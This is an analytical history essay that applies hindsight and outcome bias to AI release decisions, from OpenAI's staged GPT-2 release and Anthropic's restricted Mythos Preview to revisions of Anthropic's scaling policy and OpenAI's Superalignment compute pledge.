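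Hao explains OpenAI mainly in organisational terms. She describes it as an empire that has to keep growing, and says rumours about competitors hurried the release of both GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, writing in the *New Yorker*, focus on whether Altman can be trusted, so their explanation is mainly personal. The two explanations conflict less than they seem to, because Hao is largely explaining why OpenAI released models when it did, while Farrow and Marantz are explaining why Altman told people different things.

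A personal explanation is stronger if the person behaved the same way in other jobs, or if others in the same position behaved differently. Farrow and Marantz looked for the first kind of evidence among Altman's former partners at Y Combinator. Mira Murati's conduct is some evidence of the second kind, because she worked under the same deadlines and still made sure that GPT-4 Turbo went to the Deployment Safety Board. An organisational explanation is stronger if different people under the same pressure make the same decision. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI because they distrusted its leaders, and in 2026 they too gave up a promise to pause, citing their competitors. According to Fortune (2026), a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that September said that its staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

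The episodes involving the Deployment Safety Board, from the Indian test to GPT-4 Turbo, may show Altman's dishonesty, or a company gradually coming to treat review as optional. His colleagues' reaction in 2023 favours the first explanation, because neither Murati nor Jason Kwon behaved as though skipping the review had become normal. A complete list of the board's reviews, with every exception and who agreed to it, would be much stronger evidence.

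Historians are unlikely to get that list from the lawsuits, because the lawyers were looking for evidence of what particular people intended. Vaughan could test the story about bad managers because a public commission had collected years of routine engineering paperwork and deposited it in an archive.

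## Judging a decision by what happened afterwards

The 34 people who discussed the weather forecast on the night before *Challenger*'s last launch did not know that the shuttle would be destroyed, but everyone who has studied their discussion since then knew it from the start. Readers of AI history, too, often know how a release turned out before they learn what the company was choosing between.

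Knowing how a decision turned out can mislead people who judge it in two ways. *Hindsight bias* is the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was. Someone who says OpenAI should have seen in 2019 that GPT-2 would do little harm may be showing this bias. *Outcome bias* is the tendency to rate a decision by its outcome instead of by what the decision-maker knew. A person is showing outcome bias if they accept that OpenAI couldn't have known, but still think less of the decision because little harm followed.

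### Fischhoff's experiments

In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to his papers on the subject, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff credits the historian Roberta Wohlstetter with part of the idea for his research. Her 1962 book on Pearl Harbor explained how people came to blame the American naval commander for missing signals that had been hard to pick out before the attack.

Fischhoff ran his experiments with students in Israel and published them in 1975. In the first, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), students read a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group did not learn the outcome. Four other groups each read an extra sentence stating that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened, so three of the groups read a false one. All the students then estimated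 how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

Students who had not read a result gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. The estimated chance of a Gurkha victory rose from 21.3% to 38.4% among students who believed it had happened. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using four different events, and in every one students rated the reported outcome as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

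Students' beliefs about who had won also affected which facts they thought mattered. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one class rated this fact 5.78 if they thought the British had won and 4.11 if they thought the Gurkhas had. Something similar can happen to a reader of OpenAI's first post on GPT-2, which lists "more capable dialogue agents" second among four possible benefits of such models. That item now looks like a prediction of ChatGPT, but in 2019 it was just one entry on the list, between writing assistants and translation.

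Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. Fischhoff asked 80 other students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, and they still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points more likely. When he asked 94 more to guess what uninformed students would say, the difference was 8.7 points. In a separate study, he and Ruth Beyth asked people to predict the results of Richard Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Up to six months later, the participants remembered giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened. A researcher recalling in 2026 what he expected from GPT-2 in 2019 may misremember in the same way.

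Attempts to repeat the 1975 work have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021) closely repeated the second experiment, using 890 people, and found a clear effect, averaging 0.60 standard deviations. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists that success alongside two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The failures are a reason not to rely on the exact size of Fischhoff's numbers, but the bias itself has much wider support. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review of the field, counted more than 800 papers on it and cited evidence from labour disputes, medical diagnoses and terrorist attacks.

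### The same operation, with two endings

Hindsight bias alone could make people judge a decision more harshly after a disaster, because the decision looks reckless if the disaster seems to have been likely. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, tested whether outcomes also affect judgments directly. They told people the odds, so that people would not have to estimate how likely the result had been.

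In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him working. A bypass operation would relieve it and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students, told to judge the quality of the thinking, rated this and similar decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The physician's decision scored 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings had shown the bias anyway.

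In another experiment, 40 people rated choices between sums of money on a scale from 30 to −30. They rated a man who gave up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. The gamble's result affected their ratings even when he took the $200 instead. They rated him at 15.1 if the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

This finding has held up better than Fischhoff's. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people and showed each only one ending, which is closer to how people encounter decisions in real life. The effect was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in 1988. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

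This bias can help companies as well as hurt them. For example, Anthropic's choice to keep its first Claude private in 2022 looks like a greater sacrifice because ChatGPT then succeeded.

### What the Ideal Chronicler could not write

Some true statements about the past require hindsight. In 1965 the philosopher Arthur Danto imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down immediately. Even this chronicler could not have written in 1618 that the Thirty Years War began that year, because the statement depends on how long the war lasted. Danto called statements that describe one event by referring to a later one *narrative sentences*. Historians use them constantly, so a perfect record made at the time would still lack much of what they write.

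*What did Danto show?*, a recent reassessment, agrees that the Chronicler's record would be deficient as history but denies that Danto's examples require a special theory of historical explanation. That criticism does not undermine the part of his argument that matters here.

OpenAI's February 2019 post on GPT-2 credits seven authors, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark. These three helped found Anthropic in 2021, so a historian can now write that some of Anthropic's future founders helped announce that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2. A history can therefore be revised without new documents, because later events can make new descriptions of an old decision true.

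A true narrative sentence can still mislead if readers treat the later event as part of the reason for the earlier one. The three authors could not have been following Anthropic's principles, because Anthropic did not yet exist. Their move from OpenAI to Anthropic makes it plausible that they took ideas about release with them, but only documents or testimony about those ideas could establish that they did.

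### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. OpenAI published a technical paper, code for generating text and a model less than a tenth the size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code.

The company worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It did not report having seen any of these uses. It also admitted that some researchers could build the same model themselves. It argued only that withholding the model would mean fewer organisations had it at first and would give people time to discuss the implications.

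According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the industry "rolled its eyes", but not every critic was dismissive. Howard argued for release because he thought the case for it had received little thoughtful attention, and he said he wasn't ready to claim he knew the right answer.

In May, OpenAI released a second model, with 355 million parameters, and shared the two larger ones with selected partners. It released a model with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November. OpenAI first gave the sizes of the two smallest models as 117 and 345 million parameters, then corrected them to 124 and 355 million, so a historian who took the old and new figures for different models could count six models instead of four.

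The follow-up reports contained evidence for both sides. In August OpenAI wrote that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, which supported critics who had called withholding the model futile. But none of the groups had publicly released a full-size model, and some had adopted staged releases of their own. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist would. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious.

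By November OpenAI was less worried about releasing the full model. In another Cornell survey, people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the model already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had trained versions of GPT-2 on four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism, and shown that extremists could adapt it to produce propaganda. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

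That last finding covers nine months in which OpenAI was withholding the full model and the public had only the smaller ones. It therefore cannot show that releasing the full model in February would have been harmless, and a critic who cites it against the decision to withhold is misusing it.

### GPT-2 after ChatGPT and after Mythos

Before ChatGPT appeared, researchers were treating the GPT-2 release as a method that could be improved. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) described OpenAI as hoping to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It proposed a neutral board to decide who should get early access to future models.

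*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) came out less than three months after ChatGPT. Its author, Irene Solaiman, had worked on the GPT-2 release at OpenAI. She acknowledged the controversy but presented staged release as a tactic that some still recommended, and defined it as gradual release "over a predetermined amount of time". GPT-2 fits this definition badly because OpenAI announced no schedule in February 2019, and in August it was still warning that misuse or a partner's findings might change its plan to publish the full model. Solaiman also compared GPT-2 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days into its staged release in 2022, and OpenAI's nine-month release looks orderly by comparison.

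OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 became a precedent when Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* described that decision as the last time a major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public, and said OpenAI had "temporarily withheld" the model. "Temporarily" makes this what Arthur Danto called a narrative sentence, one that describes an event in light of later events, because in February 2019 nobody knew whether OpenAI would ever release the full model.

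The Decoder wrote that OpenAI had declared GPT-2 "too dangerous to release", but that phrase does not appear in OpenAI's announcement, which was much more hesitant. The firmer wording makes OpenAI look more foolish for releasing the model after nine months. The Decoder also observed that Anthropic had "real evidence" this time. The contrast is fair, but its implied criticism of OpenAI could have been made in 2019 rather than 2026, because anyone reading the announcement then could see that the harms were hypothetical.

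### Restricting Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and gave access to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, so that they could repair their own systems first. According to Willison's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. Willison wrote that day that the restriction sounded necessary to him. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) lists some of the evidence the company offered, including a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted that Anthropic had announced no plans for a commercial release.

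At the time, Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, urged Anthropic to release the model to everyone instead, with safeguards that erred on the side of refusing security questions or passed risky ones to a weaker model. He argued that a developer learns much more about a model once the public is using it.

Sceptics soon had more support. In mid-May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing attacks. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that some people in cybersecurity thought the wider reaction was overblown. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin reconsidered an alarmed video he had presented days after the announcement, and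 put himself at "50/50" on whether the danger had been exaggerated.

Epoch AI, a research group, published the fullest outside review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), on June 11. It separated finding a flaw from *exploit development*, working out how to use a known flaw in an attack. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of one to five. The ranges overlap a little, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was much better. Some sceptics had concluded otherwise because they were using results from an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

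The sceptics did better on the question of finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations in May were 262% above the 2025 level. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. Their lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the tools they had already used.

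Epoch AI's review used information that came after the decision, but much of it concerned what the model could already do in April. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which found a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, is the same kind of evidence. Such tests are a fair check on what Anthropic claimed to know. The argument that GPT-5.5 came out without causing a catastrophe is different because it is about consequences that nobody could have observed on April 7.

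On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This closely resembled what Barak had suggested in April. The June release doesn't show that Anthropic could have done the same in April, when the safeguards may not have been ready and its partners had not yet had two months to repair their software. Anthropic's test records for the safeguards would show how early it could have released the model. Later in June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in models anyone can download had made the dispute irrelevant. That progress may be a good reason to change policy in June, but it is weak evidence about whether a head start for defenders was worth having in April.

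The table separates judgements that the companies could have made on the day from those that depended on later information.

| Judgement | Date | Main basis | Available when the company decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howard: there was a case for releasing GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI's announcement | Yes |
| OpenAI: no strong evidence that people were misusing GPT-2 | November 2019 | Nine months with smaller models in public use | No |
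| The Decoder: Mythos Preview came with evidence that GPT-2 lacked | 2026 | Comparison of the two announcements | The lack of evidence in 2019, yes; the comparison, no |
| Willison: restricting Mythos Preview sounded necessary | April 2026 | Anthropic's announcement | Yes |
| Insurance Journal: early fears looked overstated | May 2026 | The first month after the announcement | No |
| Epoch AI: the advance in exploit development was real | June 2026 | Outside tests, some of them new | The ability, yes; most of the outside results, no |
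| Uren: the debate was moot | June 2026 | Newer downloadable models | No |

### A method, tried on GPT-2

Since people who try to ignore an outcome mostly fail, a historian needs a procedure that doesn't depend on willpower. One is to answer four questions in order, using only documents from before the result for the first three, and to write down each answer before going on:

1. What did the decision-makers know?
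2. What else could they have learned cheaply?
3. What options did they have, and what odds did they give?
4. What happened?

In February 2019 OpenAI knew that GPT-2 could write plausible text about half the time on familiar topics and much less often on technical ones. It also knew that political groups were already using fake accounts and that other laboratories could build a similar model. It did not know how convincing readers would find the text or how soon someone else would publish an equivalent model.

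OpenAI could have learned more about the readers for very little money. Cornell's surveys and Middlebury's work on propaganda came after the announcement, but OpenAI could probably have arranged both in confidence beforehand. This is the best criticism of the decision that doesn't rely on hindsight. The early results would probably have strengthened the case for caution and given critics less reason to suspect a publicity stunt.

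OpenAI's options included publishing everything, publishing only the paper, and sharing the full model privately with researchers while releasing a small one to the public. It adopted the last option in May, and its February post doesn't explain why it didn't start there. OpenAI gave no odds, so a historian can only ask what odds would have justified waiting. Let *p* be the chance that immediate release would cause serious harm that a delay would prevent, *H* the size of that harm, and *C* the loss caused by the delay. Waiting is the better choice if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*. If *H* is fifty times *C*, *p* has to be above 2%.

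The delay did little harm because OpenAI could still publish the weights later, but could never take them back once they were out. But *p* was smaller than the chance of misuse, because a delay would prevent nothing if another group published an equivalent model first. A short delay was therefore reasonable given what OpenAI knew, though people who put *p* below 2% could reasonably disagree. The lack of strong evidence of misuse by November belongs to the fourth question and hardly changes this answer, because even someone who put the risk at 5% would have expected nothing serious to happen.

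### Results as evidence of judgement

Some readers will object that this method lets bad decision-makers off too easily, because people with good judgement get better results in the long run, which makes results evidence of judgement. Baron and Hershey accept that results are evidence. They write that an observer who knows only that a decision ended in a shuttle accident can reasonably suspect at first that somebody decided badly. Results are especially useful when the decision-makers knew things that the observer doesn't, or have reasons to hide what they knew. They become less informative as the record of the decision gets fuller.

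How much an outcome reveals about each side's judgement also depends on how likely each side thought it was. Suppose that OpenAI had put the chance of serious misuse of the full GPT-2 at 10%, that its critics had put it at 1%, and that nothing serious happened after the release. That outcome had a 99% chance by the critics' estimate and a 90% chance by OpenAI's. It therefore favours the critics' estimate by a factor of only 1.1, which is too little to show whose judgement was better.

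A long series of releases would be more revealing than a single release. If a company gave each of twenty comparable models a 10% chance of causing serious harm and none did, it was either lucky or too pessimistic, since the chance of twenty harmless releases would be about 12% (0.9²⁰). At 1% each, the chance would be about 82%, so that record would be nearly seven times as likely under the lower estimate. This comparison requires the company to have written down its estimates beforehand and released the models, because there is no way to observe what the public would have done with a model that stayed private.

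## Safety promises that were later changed

In September 2023 Anthropic promised in writing to pause if it could not make its next models safe. It withdrew the promise in February 2026. Critics have since accused it of abandoning a policy, hiding the change and rewriting history, and each accusation requires different evidence.

A company changes a *policy* when it decides to act differently in future, makes a *silent edit* when it alters a published text without telling readers, and changes the *story* when it gives a new account of what the old policy meant. Anthropic announced its February revision on the day it took effect, so it changed its policy openly. People disagree about how far the old policy ever bound the company, and comparing the two texts cannot settle the question.

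### Promises, intentions and predictions

A *promise* invites other people to rely on what the speaker will do, a *stated intention* reports a present plan, and a *prediction* is a guess about what will happen. Anthropic (2023) used all three in the first version of its scaling policy. It wrote "we commit to" before its promises, such as defining the tests for each level of danger before training models at the level below. It wrote "we intend" when describing its plan to avoid models whose risks it was not ready for, and "we expect" when guessing that most later changes to the policy would be incremental.

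A company breaks a promise if it fails to do what it said and nobody has released it from the promise. It can honestly drop an intention if it meant it when it announced it. A prediction can only be right or wrong. Anthropic's prediction was right by a simple count, since five of the seven updates up to May 2026 were small, but one of the other two removed the promise to pause.

"We will" is harder to classify, because people use it for both promises and predictions. Anthropic was making a promise when it wrote that it would manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training", but a prediction when it wrote that its early ideas about higher levels of danger "will likely change a lot".

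Anthropic also reserved the right to amend the policy, with the approval of its directors and after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This made its promise weaker than an ordinary one, but Anthropic had still promised, at least, to follow the published text until it published another.

### The scaling policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic modeled the policy's structure on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each AI Safety Level, or ASL, matched a range of model capabilities with the protections that models in that range needed. Anthropic placed its existing models at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and act alone. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability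 to build models outgrew its ability to put the required protections in place.

The full sentence is slightly less direct, because Anthropic wrote that its commitment to the levels "thus implies" this one. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote more softly that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, prepared for the British government, has almost the same phrase. Most readers would still call the commitment a promise. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, treats it as one, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

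From the start, Anthropic could imagine loosening its rules in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competition did not qualify, and Anthropic added in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous.

By May 2025 Anthropic had nearly reversed that footnote. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" for its own models, because it would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become, and press the US government to act. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, quotes a similar clause from version 2.

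Anthropic's changelog for 2024 and 2025 does not mention this clause. Anyone could find it by comparing the documents, but a reader who relied on the changelog would have missed the clearest step towards the 2026 revision.

The table is based on the changelog and the list of versions that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its website, as of late May 2026.

| Version | In force from | What Anthropic did |
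|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Promised to pause or delay if safeguards fell behind |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced many specific tests with general standards; allowed six months between full rounds of testing instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Added thresholds; dropped the promise to define each level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
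| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause whatever rivals did; added safety roadmaps and regular risk reports |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified one threshold; stated that it remained free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |

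Some of these changes were bigger than Anthropic's short descriptions suggest. On its website, it called version 2.1 a set of minor updates and mentioned a new commitment to reconsider its thresholds periodically. It said only in the changelog that it was dropping its promise to define each level's tests in advance.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard earlier in the same month that the company first had to meet it. Anthropic argued that the danger at this level came much more from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards than from the few employees who might be able to steal it. That may well be right, but relaxing a standard just before it applies gives outsiders less evidence that the company would have met the original one.

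Anthropic has also admitted to small breaches. In October 2024 it reported that it had completed its latest tests three days late and, in one area, had not designed them to give the safety margin its policy required. It judged the risk minimal. The new version of the policy, published the same day, extended the interval between tests and dropped the fixed margin. A historian should record both the breaches and the revision, because the tests were late under the rule in force when Anthropic ran them.

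### The February 2026 revision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company also began to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it described as "not hard commitments", and said it would grade its own progress.

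Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. In the first, it has built, or is about to build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, in which case Anthropic will match them. It has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, the situation that worried many supporters of the original policy.

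It also became harder for outsiders to check whether a model was "highly capable". In 2025 Anthropic had given a figure for the corresponding threshold. It estimated that *effective compute*, a measure combining computing power with better methods, had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years' growth in one year would be roughly a thousandfold (35²). In version 3.0 Anthropic dropped the figure, referred only to compressing two years of progress into one, and left itself to determine when a model could do this. In version 3.1 it explained that "progress" meant the progress of AI capabilities as a whole, not the productivity of researchers.

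Anthropic (2026) explained the revision partly by the weakness of its tests. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

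Anthropic also thought that some later safeguards might be impossible for any one company to build. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

Anthropic's case for the change depends on its argument about competitors. It now reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The difficulty of the safeguards does not explain the change by itself, because in 2023 Anthropic had already warned that higher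 levels might require technical breakthroughs and had promised to pause if it could not meet the requirements.

Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023, as its footnote shows. Its hope that others would follow had changed the most. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that "we misjudged what the environment would look like". This is a reasonable explanation for changing a policy, but also an admission that the original promise depended on a forecast most readers would not have noticed in it.

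Several prominent critics did not think Anthropic should keep the promise just because it had made it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to drop it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking its word. thezvi thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it would have had to pause, but still thought it had broken promises people had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach.

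Critics complain that Anthropic gained trust, staff and tolerance from its promise and kept all three after withdrawing it. Anthropic's defenders can reply that nobody should have relied so heavily on a document that the company could amend. That is a good answer to someone who had read only the policy, but a worse one to someone whom Anthropic employees had assured that the policy would hold.

thezvi goes too far when he concludes that there are now "no commitments, only statements of intent". Anthropic still promises to publish risk reports every three to six months, to record changes to the policy and to delay in the two situations described above. But he is right that it gave up the general promise, which was the one that had made the policy famous.

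### What employees said the policy meant

Before the revision, someone complained online that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, replied that the conditions under which it "commits to pausing" were "very clear", and accused the critic of not having read the policy. After the revision, according to thezvi, Hubinger maintained that he had said only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them.

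Hubinger's first reply, read literally, supports him, since the complaint had been about clarity. But he was replying with some scorn to a person who doubted that Anthropic would stop, and most readers would have concluded that the company had bound itself. He had also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force a pause, which suggests that he sincerely expected them to matter. By April 2026, a prediction market on the question stood at about zero.

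Habryka says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He says that Holden Karnofsky, who joined the company after 2023 and argued for the revision, was an exception and always described the policy to him as a weaker kind of commitment. If Habryka remembers these conversations correctly, people at Anthropic disagreed about how binding their policy was, and it may have had no single original meaning for historians to recover.

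Anthropic described the commitment it gave up in surprisingly strong terms. In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it wrote that it had previously committed to safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". That fits the 2023 text better than the 2025 one, which already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without them. A company trying to play down a broken promise would probably have drawn attention to the 2025 clause.

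### Did Anthropic promise not to advance the frontier?

Habryka had many of these conversations because of an older grievance. He believed Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier of AI capability. By 2026 Claude was among the leading models, so if the company made that promise, it broke it.

None of Anthropic's relevant published passages contains a promise not to advance the frontier of AI capability. A reader could infer from its March 2023 explanation of why it had held back its first Claude that it preferred to follow rather than lead, but it was describing a single decision. In its scaling policy that September, it wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more powerful models but to make their use safe. In 2025 it wrote that it had recognised since its founding the need to address risks "as we push the boundaries of AI capability". Published text is the best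 evidence of what a company told everyone but poor evidence of what its employees told particular people, and a sentence from 2025 is weak evidence of what anyone said in 2022.

The evidence that Anthropic promised not to push the frontier comes mostly from private conversations. Ruben Bloom, in a post that thezvi quotes, recalls Anthropic employees telling him in 2022 that "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier", as a reason to worry less about the company. Habryka acknowledges that the evidence for this promise is "largely private". Such reports can establish that some employees said something like this, especially if several listeners wrote it down separately, but not that those employees had the authority to commit the company.

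Whether the statement was an intention or a commitment depends on the exact verb, and people remember exact words badly. "We don't want to push the frontier" would have been an intention, but a listener could easily have come to remember it as a commitment over four years. Bloom and Habryka have both worked on LessWrong, so they have probably compared memories. thezvi, who had the same impression, acknowledges that the message may have changed a good deal as people passed it on.

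The later denials are even harder to use as evidence. thezvi reports that people were told "we never promised not to do that", but he names nobody and seems to be paraphrasing. According to Habryka, many employees disputed that Anthropic had violated a promise. Some may have meant that Anthropic had never made one, and others that its models had not yet overtaken anyone else's. A denial is good evidence of the speaker's present position, but it would be evidence about 2022 only if the speaker had taken part in the conversations.

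The philosopher Robert Long suggested that the claim did not strictly follow from Anthropic's official position but was "a strong impression they gave off and benefited from". The evidence supports about as much as Long suggested. Emails to recruits or presentations to investors from 2021 and 2022 could show whether the company's leaders ever said more. They might also support the separate charge that the leaders knew about the impression and chose not to correct it.

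### Twenty per cent of what?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI wrote that it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we’ve secured to date to this effort". Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Fortune (2024) quotes a longer version of the pledge, "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

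The team lasted ten months, until May 2024, when both its leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded it. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power. OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips, according to reports summarised by Quartz. Two years later, *The New Yorker* put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

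In the summer of 2024, OpenAI wrote to US senators who had asked about the pledge. It said the 20% had always been for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that "we continue to uphold this commitment". Altman said the same in public.

The pledge's wording was ambiguous even before this reply. One of Fortune's sources said that OpenAI had never made clear whether it meant "20% each year for four years" or "5% a year for four years". If the company had secured 100 units of computing power a year by July 2023, the team could have expected either 20 units a year or 5. Neither amount would grow with the company, because the pledge covered only what OpenAI had secured "to date". If the total rose to 300 units a year, the team's share would be less than 7% under the first reading and less than 2% under the second.

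So a share of 1% to 2% does not necessarily mean that OpenAI broke the pledge. For 5 units to be that small a share, OpenAI's total would have to have grown by a factor of 2.5 to 5, which is conceivable for a company buying chips as fast as it could. For 20 units, the total would have to have grown by a factor of 10 to 20 within the team's short life, which is very unlikely. If the reported share is right, OpenAI almost certainly broke the pledge if it meant 20 units, but may have kept it if it meant 5. "Secured" is also ambiguous, since it could include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

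OpenAI's claim that the pledge covered safety work across the company is a change of story unless documents from 2023 support it. The company announced the team and the computing power in the same sentence, and "this effort" most naturally refers to the team's work. The phrase is hard to apply to all of OpenAI's safety work, some of which has nothing to do with superhuman AI.

The anonymous sources could be right about the team and OpenAI could also be right about its total spending on safety. People who worked with the team would have known about its refused requests for computing power, but not necessarily how much other safety projects used. They also spoke while former staff were still at risk from OpenAI's exit agreements, which may explain why none gave their name. The company's allocation records, together with a 2023 definition of what counted as safety work, could settle the matter.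 A definition written after the dispute began would be much less useful.

### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax returns

American charities must describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they deserve their exemption. Willison (2026) collected OpenAI's descriptions for every year from 2016 to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*. In the 2016 return, OpenAI said it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology" and to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the 2018 return, it dropped a sentence about openly sharing its plans. In the 2021 return, it described developing safe AI itself rather than helping the world to do so.

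The word "safely" first appeared in OpenAI's tax return for 2022, in the phrase "safely benefits humanity". It remained in the company's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. In its return for 2024, OpenAI removed the word and cut the description to one sentence, which said that its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that the word "safely" was missing and connected its removal with OpenAI's growing focus on profit. Fortune (2026) then reported incorrectly that the word had been in every previous return, when it had been in only two of the eight. Fortune was still right about the larger point, because all eight mentioned safe AI in some form and the new description does not.

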